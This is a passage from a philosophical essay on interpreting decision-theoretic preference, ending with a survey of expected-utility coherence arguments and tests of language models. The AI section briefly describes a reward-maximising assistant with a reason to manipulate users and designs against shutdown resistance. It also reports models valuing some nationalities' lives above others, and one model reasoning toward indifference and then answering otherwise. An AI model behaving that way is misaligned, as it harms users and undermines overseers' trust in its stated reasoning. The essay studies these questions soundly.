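If the claim is empirical, the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. If we always explained such choices by adding a special pleasure, such as pleasure in a large percentage discount, "utility" would mean whatever is left of a preference once we have taken out belief, not the desire we set out to explain. It doesn't help to say that people come close to maximising expected utility, because rival theories such as prospect theory fit their choices more closely. A defender might claim only that if our preferences did satisfy the axioms,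 the theorem's numbers would describe our minds. Meacham and Weisberg compare this with the claim that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires, since nobody has met a perfect utilitarian and there are many ways to imagine one.

The claim could instead be a definition, with "degree of belief" just meaning the number a representation theorem yields. People who violate the axioms would then have no degrees of belief, and people who satisfy them would maximise expected utility by definition, so no one could violate the norm of maximising it.

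This last point is similar to a difficulty that Buchak raised for constitutive axioms. She answered that an agent need only come close to satisfying them. In *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, Neth (2023) instead proves a theorem whose rationality assumptions are weaker than expected utility maximisation and uses it to measure the beliefs of partly irrational agents. This removes the objection that the theorems apply to almost nobody, but not the objection from Holmes, whose preferences would yield the same measurements before and after the blow.

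Meacham and Weisberg would treat belief and desire as everyday notions that psychologists have to refine. They would defend norms of choice as people defend norms in ethics, by weighing reasons and considering cases, which is roughly what Allais did.

### Two instructions to maximise

Second, they criticise the move from axioms to norms. Suppose Jones has a glass of single malt whisky in front of him and, given what he believes and wants, drinking it would maximise his expected utility. He pours it down the sink instead. All his other preferences are equally austere, and together they match those of some puritan who maximises expected utility.

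Jones has broken the norm "maximise the utility you have", but he has complied with the norm "be such that some utility function fits you", since the puritan's function fits him perfectly. Buchak's car buyer, in the first section, violated both norms by having inconsistent preferences.

Only the second instruction follows from the axioms. It adds nothing to them, because having preferences that fit some utility function is the same as satisfying the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg conclude that the theorem does not help to defend this norm, because the norm was already the argument's first premise.

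The case also bears on whether the axioms presuppose ends. The first instruction makes sense only for someone whose preferences can serve or fail to serve his desires. Jones can follow the second while frustrating every desire he has, because it does not mention desires. A norm that people can follow by consistently defeating their own purposes is hard to describe as a norm of instrumental rationality.

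### Economics without psychology

If preference is defined as choice, Jones cannot have chosen against his preference. He chose to pour the whisky away, so he preferred to, and pouring it away had the higher utility. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this approach in "The Case for Mindless Economics", circulated in 2005 and published in 2008. Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, quotes their view that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. For them, a person prefers x to y if and only if the person would choose x over y given the opportunity. The position owes much to Samuelson's attempt to explain consumer behaviour without referring to feelings.

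Behavioural economists wanted models to include the psychological causes of decisions. Gul and Pesendorfer replied that economists should try to describe and predict choices, not study what causes them. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in Gul and Pesendorfer's paper. The first, about evidence, is that only people's choices can count for or against an economic theory. The second, about meaning, is that two theories are the same if they imply the same choices. The third, about method, is that a theory must represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of something.

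The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices reveal preferences only when we also know what the person believes. Suppose a man who wants coffee takes a pot of tea because he thinks it contains coffee. An observer who knows what is in the pots will record that he chose tea over coffee. The example of Karla's umbrella in the fourth section was ambiguous for the same reason.

Moscati also reports other critics, who point out that economic models contain many preferences between options that the agent cannot choose between. A firm may prefer that its rival stay out of a market, but only the rival can decide this. Game theorists still need the firm's preference to predict how it will act. Gul and Pesendorfer's own 2001 model of temptation relies on such preferences. Maurice's preference between two ways of staying at home raised the same difficulty for the axioms.

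Hausman instead defines a preference as a "total comparative evaluation", a judgement that takes in everything the person considers relevant, including moral commitments. Moscati and the philosopher Erik Angner think this requires too much thought from people, and that economists in practice treat preferences more like simple desires. Francesco Guala takes a position between these two views, defining a preference as a disposition to choose in certain circumstances, given certain beliefs. He holds that the mechanism behind this disposition is mostly psychological in people but not in committees, jellyfish or robots.

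The philosopher Don Ross defends Gul and Pesendorfer by arguing that economics is about markets, so the choices that matter are those of whole populations. The man with the wrong pot would then hardly affect the data. This may justify ignoring psychology in a study of the demand for coffee, but many economists model individual decisions, and Ross's defence does not cover that work.

### Mental states as scientific posits

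Dietrich and List compare beliefs and desires with electrons. Physicists see only the trail of droplets an electron leaves in a cloud chamber, but they believe in electrons because their best theories depend on them. Economists could believe in preferences for the same reason.

They think Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists use broken pots as evidence for theories about how people lived. Similarly, an economist could rely entirely on records of choices and still have a theory about what people want. The evidence need not stay fixed, either. Microscopes let scientists see many things that earlier scientists could only guess at, and economists could come to use what people say, or measurements of their bodies, alongside what they choose.

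An economist can accept mental states without having to study brains. Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists shouldn't try to reduce decisions to the activity of neurons. But they think it's a mistake to conclude from this that economics must do without minds, because describing someone's reasons is a different level of description from describing their brain cells.

This is a good reply to the claim about meaning. Ann, Beth and Carol make the same choices, so Gul and Pesendorfer would have to say that a theory describing Ann and a theory describing Carol are the same theory. Yet if Carol learned that the prize would be paid on a dry day whatever the weather during the bet, she might start choosing differently from Ann. An economist who knew why Carol made her earlier choices would have expected this.

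It is less clear which mental states the comparison supports. Moscati objects to the 2016 published version of the argument, which holds that we should accept as real whatever our best theories posit. Some researchers explain decisions by simple rules of thumb, without mentioning preferences. If their approach is as respectable as the preference-based one, we don't know which posits to accept. Scientists also accepted electrons because theories that posit them made accurate predictions, whereas expected utility theory has a poor record of predicting individual choices. A mentalist who follows the evidence may conclude that people have desires and beliefs that do not fit the axioms.

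### Different readings for different uses

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalistic reading is better for describing people, but that anyone who uses the theory as a norm needs the behavioural one. This may be surprising, since economists who want to describe behaviour favour the behavioural reading.

There is a good case for the normative half of this claim. If utilities are real quantities in the mind, such as strengths of desire, we need a reason to rank gambles by their average utility. Allais's prudent person could be cautious about satisfying desires just as other people are cautious about money, and Wedgwood conceded the same about goodness. If utilities only represent preferences, we don't have to defend averaging separately. It follows from completeness, independence and the other axioms, so we can ask whether people should satisfy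 those.

Okasha defines the behavioural reading as the view that utilities and degrees of belief merely represent an agent's preferences. Gul and Pesendorfer also hold that preferences merely represent choices. Someone can accept the first view and reject the second. Savage's discomfort on noticing three circular preferences makes sense if preferences are attitudes he can compare and revise, even if his utilities only summarise them. So an argument that utility needs a behavioural reading does not show that preference should be defined as choice.

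Thoma defends the behavioural reading of preference even for explaining actions, the purpose that seems to suit it least. Most philosophers think decision theory refines our ordinary explanations of actions, such as that someone drank from a mug because she wanted coffee and believed the mug contained some. Since these explanations refer to states of mind, it seems that preferences must be states of mind too.

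Thoma replies that the two kinds of attitude have different objects. In the ordinary explanation, the agent simply wants coffee. In decision theory, outcomes must include everything relevant to the choice, so she prefers something like drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when she is not running late, with enough left for her flatmate. The agent probably doesn't have a separate attitude to each such combination, even when she acts deliberately and sensibly. Thoma thinks we should instead treat the detailed preferences as a record of what the agent would choose, and then look for patterns. If the agent always leaves the last cup, we can infer that she likes coffee and is considerate, and those two attitudes explain her behaviour.

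The behavioural reading also lets decision theorists leave open what causes choices. People choose from habit, from impulse, from a sense of duty and after long thought, and psychologists disagree about how these work. Researchers have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. If the choices are consistent enough, the same mathematics fits them all, and the theorist need not assume that a pigeon judges one option to be better all things considered.

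Thoma concedes that the theorist has to describe the options in a way that fits what the agent believes about them, which deals with the case of the man who mistook tea for coffee. Thoma argues that this brings in beliefs but not desires. Moscati, commenting on an earlier version of this defence, agrees that the black box has benefits but says that Thoma leaves out its drawbacks. When people systematically violate a theory, an economist may need to know why, and Thoma allows that it may then be desirable to look inside the box.

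Beliefs alone may also not tell the theorist how finely to describe the options. The coffee drinker believes that one cup is left and also that it is Tuesday. If the theorist includes both facts in the description, hardly any option comes up twice and, as in Maurice's case, no choices can violate the axioms. To include the last cup but leave out the day, the theorist has to guess what the drinker cares about, or try both descriptions and keep the one that better predicts her choices.

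### What economists use axioms for

Ran Spiegler rejects Gul and Pesendorfer's definition of preferences as choices, but he still recommends working out which choices each new psychological model allows. Moscati quotes him as saying that this safeguards against "misleading interpretation of the model's assumptions". A model may come with a vivid story about temptation or regret, and a theorem can show that it allows exactly the same choices as an older model with a duller story. An economist who knew that Beth's preferences satisfy all the axioms would not cite her choices as evidence of risk aversion.

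"How (Not) to Do Decision Theory" (2010), by Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman, gives more weight to a model's story about how people decide. Dekel and Lipman also want theories that predict choices, but they think a believable story can be a reason to trust a model's predictions in situations where nobody has tested it. Carol's case is an example, because Ann's model and Carol's fit the same past choices but give different predictions for what would happen if the prizes changed.

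Gilboa and his co-authors see axioms partly as a means of honest persuasion. This partly answers Meacham and Weisberg's complaint that a theorem does nothing to defend the norm. A theorem adds no premise to the argument, but people who accept the axioms can learn from it what they have committed themselves to.

None of these uses requires the axioms to be true of anyone. A theorist who wants to know what a model implies only needs axioms equivalent to it, and one who wants to persuade a listener needs axioms the listener accepts.

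### Whether the behavioural reading is free of norms

One version of the behavioural reading makes no claim about how anyone should choose. An economist stipulates what counts as the same option, treats preference as a disposition to choose, and proposes the axioms as a hypothesis about those dispositions. The economist still needs standards for a good model, such as accuracy and simplicity, just as a physicist does. Gul and Pesendorfer's demand that theories take the form of maximising something is also a rule for economists, not for the shoppers whose choices they model.

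The drawback, as with Cathy's bets in the fifth section, is that such an economist can't call anyone's choices a mistake. The economist also can't tell the shopper to maximise expected utility, since utility is only a summary of what the shopper would choose anyway.

Economists usually bring norms back in when they give advice. Dietrich and List report that Gul and Pesendorfer allow one thin kind of evaluation, judging whether an arrangement is efficient by people's revealed preferences. An arrangement is inefficient in this sense if some change would give at least one person something they would choose over what they have, and give nobody something they would reject in favour of what they have. To recommend the change, an economist must assume that it is good for people to get what they would choose. This assumption is plausible in many markets, but it goes beyond describing choices, and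 the case of Jones, who would choose to pour the whisky away, is a reason to doubt that it always holds.

Interpreters who use choices to work out what people believe and want need a different assumption. Buchak's interpreter looks for the coherent preferences closest to a person's own, so the interpreter has to decide what coherence requires. Thoma's method of looking for patterns requires weaker assumptions, because an observer can infer that someone likes coffee and is considerate without supposing that her preferences satisfy independence. But if she took the last cup one morning because she was half asleep, the observer still has to treat that as a lapse rather than a change in what she values.

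## The axioms applied to artificial agents, 2008 to 2026

The axioms have predicted people's choices poorly, but some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) expect them to hold for machines. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximise expected utility, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of such systems, later defended the same view. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this view's influence on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act reliably according to people's values. If every sufficiently capable system will maximise some utility function, then making one safe means getting that function right or limiting the harm that maximising it does.

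The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent that violates the axioms can suffer avoidable losses, for example in a money pump.
2. A capable agent will avoid such losses, or will lose out to agents that do.
3. Capable agents will therefore come to satisfy the axioms.
4. By the representation theorems, they will act as if they maximise expected utility.

Defenders of the axioms as norms also rely on the first step. The second step turns the norm into a prediction that capable machines will satisfy the axioms. Savage could still defend his norm when other people kept Allais's preferences, by saying that they had made a mistake. But if a capable machine keeps such preferences, the prediction is false. Its defenders could answer that the machine is not yet capable enough, but they would then need a measure of capability that doesn't include satisfying the axioms.

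### Utility functions over whole histories

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can range over whole histories. Suppose a robot has an apple and two coins. It receives two offers in turn, each to pay one coin and swap the fruit it holds for the other kind.

| First offer | Second offer | What the robot has at the end | Utility of the history |
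|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Swap | Apple, no coins | 1 |
| Swap | Keep | Pear, one coin | 0 |
| Keep | Swap | Pear, one coin | 0 |
| Keep | Keep | Apple, two coins | 0 |

The robot swaps both times, so it ends up with the apple it started with and two fewer coins. Its behaviour fits the axioms because it maximises the utility function in the last column, even though it looks like the victim of a money pump. Moving the 1 to another row gives a function that fits a different robot, such as one that refuses every swap. As with Maurice's trips, when outcomes are described this finely, the axioms rule out no behaviour.

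Suppose the robot's ends concern only what it finally has. The two middle rows are then the same outcome. If the robot swaps once and keeps the pear, it must rank a pear and one coin at least as high as an apple and two coins. So when only the second offer comes, the axioms require it to accept, unless it is indifferent. If its ends concern whole histories, the axioms don't require this, because getting the pear late is a different outcome.

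Even if a robot cares only about what it holds at the end, the axioms allow it to swap twice, since it might want to get rid of its coins. To predict that it won't, we also have to assume that it wants to keep them. The axioms predict nothing until we specify what kinds of things the agent cares about, and often they predict little until we also specify some of what it wants.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a related result about systems that receive inputs and produce outputs step by step. If such a system behaves without randomness, its behaviour is the only best one for some goal and some beliefs about its surroundings. For instance, we can always suppose the system believes that any departure from what it actually does would permanently ruin its chances of success. McGregor and his co-authors suspect that explaining a real agent's behaviour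 this way will rarely be fruitful, but their theory doesn't yet provide a way to judge which goals and beliefs give a better explanation.

The claim that a machine pursues a goal can regain some content if only some goals count. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares how likely a pattern of behaviour is to arise from pursuing a randomly drawn goal with how likely it is to arise from choosing actions at random. In tests on small artificial problems with ten states and four actions, patterns that scored as more goal-directed stayed in the same state less often and could reach more of the other states. A machine that does nothing usually scores low on this measure, although some utility function over histories fits it perfectly. The score depends on how likely each goal is to be drawn, so it includes an assumption about which goals an agent is likely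 to have.

### Whether losses would make agents coherent

Thornley's 2023 post, *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes the first step of the argument for the prediction. The representation theorems don't show that agents who violate the axioms will suffer avoidable losses. That claim depends on money-pump arguments, and an agent with incomplete preferences can escape the usual pump by never taking an option worse than one it has turned down.

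Gustafsson considers it irrational to let rejected options matter in this way. This may support the norm, but it doesn't support the prediction, because an engineer could build a machine that follows Thornley's rule even if the rule is irrational. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, Thornley asks only whether the axioms will hold for advanced AI systems and takes no position on whether rationality requires them.

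The philosopher Adam Bales questioned the second step in 2023. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, he argues that behaving as an expected utility maximiser can take considerable resources and may bring only limited benefits. Suppose a machine loses $1 a year to people who exploit a cycle in its preferences, and that finding and removing such cycles would cost $50 a year in computing time. If the machine's goal is to save money, it should leave the cycle alone.

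The best defence of the prediction relies on competition rather than on machines reforming themselves. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, argues that because money pumps make agents with circular preferences poorer, competition may over time favour agents that we can model well as maximising something, even if nobody designed them to. Levine adds that developers mostly train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which gives the training an explicit objective by scoring the agents' actions with a numerical reward.

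Competition also partly answers Shah. Money, energy and computing time are useful for almost any goal, so agents that waste them will tend to do worse whatever they want. We can therefore predict that successful agents will rarely make a series of trades that leaves them with fewer resources and nothing in return. The robot that swaps twice would violate this prediction, so the prediction is not vacuous, and it is plausible where competition is strong.

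But this supports much less than the full set of axioms. Competition removes only those violations that put an agent at a disadvantage, and an agent that follows Thornley's rule can have incomplete preferences without being worse off for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite research on how competitive markets can protect people whose preferences don't fit expected utility, and how such preferences can survive evolution. The argument from training also has a gap because, as Levine notes, an agent trained to maximise a reward often does not adopt that reward as its own goal.

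### Expected utility as a standard for machines

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject expected utility theory as a standard for machines. Like many decision theorists, they don't think rationality requires completeness. They add that the theory does not explain how reasons should shape an agent's preferences or which preferences are acceptable.

They also cite the difficulty of the calculations. In 2022 the economist Modibo Camara showed that an agent can work out choices that satisfy the axioms in a reasonable time for some simple kinds of utility function, but not for many other kinds. In those harder cases, the agent can either approximately maximise its utility while breaking the axioms, or satisfy the axioms and give up even approximately good results.

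Being hard to follow doesn't by itself refute a norm, just as people's mistakes in reasoning don't refute logic. Camara's result is a stronger objection to the axioms because an agent may achieve its own goals better by breaking them. An agent that satisfies them regardless of the effect on its goals is like Jones, who poured away the whisky he wanted.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that machines with incomplete preferences might also be safer. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant separately for each task, and the assistant maximises its total reward,

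U = Σ R(sₜ, cₜ), summed over all steps t,

where sₜ is the situation at step t and cₜ is the user's instruction. If an easy question is worth 10 and a hard one is worth 6, the assistant has a reason to talk the user into asking easy questions. It behaves sensibly within each task, but its preferences also rank the tasks against each other. An assistant with no preference between tasks would lack this reason to manipulate the user. Thornley has similarly proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build machines that don't resist being switched off. If designs like these work, developers can decide whether a capable agent satisfies completeness.

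### Testing the axioms on language models

Researchers have begun to test the axioms on large language models. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4 which of two moral violations was worse. There were seven kinds of violation, such as physically harming someone or betraying one's group. The researchers used six sets of short stories, from more to less severe, and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so they did not need to repeat the questions.

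| Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| The choices follow a single ranking at least half the time for every pair | 36 of 60 |
| The choices follow a single ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair | 8 of 60 |
| The choices could come from drawing one of several transitive rankings at random each time | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the first requirement in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in 6. But reversing the order of the two stories changed the model's ranking, or the way its choices failed to form a ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Wasson and colleagues ran the models without the step-by-step reasoning that many can produce before answering, so the results may not hold for models that reason first.

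When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, and these four rankings were nearly the same. Averaging can produce a ranking that was never there, as these invented figures show:

| | A judged worse than B | B judged worse than C | A judged worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Reversed order | 40% | 45% | 90% |
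| Average | 65% | 52.5% | 65% |

The majority judgements in each of the first two rows form a cycle, but on the averages C ranks highest, then B, then A. Davidson pooled his participants' choices in a similar way when he concluded that they had been almost consistent from the start.

Reasoning seems to make language models' choices more rational. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares the risky choices of 20 models and finds that they fall into two groups. Reasoning models tend to choose rationally, regardless of the order of the options or whether a question mentions gains or losses. Conversational models are much less rational and are sensitive to both.

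Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms on several families of models, and those that reasoned before answering complied more often. The tests worked as follows:

- For completeness, the researchers asked each question twice with the options in a different order. Changing the answer or calling the options incomparable counted as a violation.
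- For transitivity, they asked about every pair in a set of three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent with the same result.
- For continuity, they offered $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points. The model should switch between the two only once.
- For independence, they checked whether mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery changed the model's preference.

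The completeness test is fairly strict. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses a looser measure, the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on offer. Jane, who could not compare £10 with her long shot, would pass the looser test by taking either option. She might fail the stricter test because her choice depended on how the offer was worded.

The continuity and independence tests also included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. One question offered a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The average winnings are $23.40 and $16.70, so a model that follows the instruction and can do the arithmetic will pass. Passing shows that the model can pursue a goal it was given, but not that any preferences of its own satisfy independence. However, Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models tended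 to maximise average winnings in other tasks without being told to.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models largely satisfied the expected utility axioms. The axioms they tested included independence, according to Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026). Some of the models' apparent goals were troubling, such as valuing the lives of people from some countries above others. Later tests found substantial incoherence, so the strength of the result is still disputed.

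Larger models and models that reason did better, which gives the prediction some support, since both are usually more capable. But none of these experiments made models compete or penalized them for inconsistency, so they don't test whether losses would make agents coherent.

### Training models to satisfy the axioms

Isaiah Andrews, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes using representation theorems to train models as well as to test them. A developer would give a model invented choice problems, measure how far its answers depart from the axioms, and penalise the departure in training, without having to supply the right answers. Andrews describes three penalties, each based on a different theorem.

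The first checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent. It is the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit staked:

L = max over stakes b of min over states ω of Σ bᵢ(1ᵢ(ω) − pᵢ), where Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to event i, 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if the event happens in state ω and 0 otherwise, and a negative stake is a bet against the event. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 both to rain and to dry weather, and the bettor stakes half a unit against each. If it rains, the bettor loses 0.2 on the first bet and wins 0.3 on the second. If it stays dry, the bettor wins 0.3 on the first and loses 0.2 on the second. The penalty is the guaranteed profit, 0.1.

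The second penalty uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. Purchases at different prices fit some utility function if and only if they satisfy a generalised form of Samuelson's axiom that also rules out cycles. The penalty is the fraction by which the budgets must shrink to remove the contradiction. In the example from the second section, the buyer spent 9 each time, when the other bundle cost 6. Shrinking both budgets to 6 removes the contradiction, so the penalty is one third.

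The third tests beliefs and utilities together, using a theorem that Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015. Suppose a model can buy tickets that pay $3 if it rains and others that pay $3 if it stays dry:

| Budget | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $2 | $1 | 11 | 8 |
| $10 | $1 | $2 | 2 | 4 |

These purchases pass Afriat's test, because the model could not have afforded the first bundle with the second budget. But a risk-averse expected utility maximiser would buy more of the tickets that cost twice as much only if it thought those tickets were at least twice as likely to pay. The first purchase implies that rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and the second implies the opposite. The penalty is about 0.27, because the contradiction disappears once we treat 8 and 11 tickets as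 too close to compare.

If a penalty is zero, some set of beliefs, some utility function, or both will fit the model's answers. But Andrews emphasises that coherence does not restrict the model's objective, and that the beliefs and utilities "could be terrible". A model that consistently preferred more deaths to fewer could pass every test. Andrews therefore wants developers to combine the penalties with other kinds of training.

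Developers would also have to decide what counts as the same agent and the same option, because the theorems don't specify either. To define the agent, Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, and requiring consistency only within that role. He also counts it as a violation if a model answers differently when the same problem is reworded, which means that an option stays the same when its description changes.

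Training of this kind would also make the axioms a specification that engineers build to. If models trained with these penalties later satisfied the axioms, that would show that the training worked, but not that capable agents become coherent without it.

### Whether a coherent ranking shows that a model has ends

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the outcomes a model ranks highly also motivate it. They asked seven models to choose between outcomes in pairs, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. They fitted a utility scale to each model's choices, using the same method as Mazeika's group. On average, the scales correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

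The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. They were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. They did each task twice, once for an outcome they had ranked high and once for one they had ranked low. A panel of other language models then compared the two pieces without being told which outcome each was for.

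| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since they did so when the instructions urged them to. They also did worse work for harmful causes, though Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

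The models' rankings were coherent enough for a utility function to predict new choices, but they did not predict how well the models wrote. This doesn't prove that the models have no ends. A conscientious translator might work equally hard for a charity she admires and one she dislikes, and Zhou and Ackerman mention another study in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations. But if a model's ranking expressed ends that guide its behaviour generally, we would expect the better outcome to make some difference to its work.

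By Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, these models have preferences because they reliably choose some outcomes over others. The mentalistic reading requires more than reliable choice. Tak and colleagues asked one model whether it preferred $20 or $30. In its reasoning, the model wrote that as an AI it had no personal preferences and could not receive money, and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but it then chose the $30.
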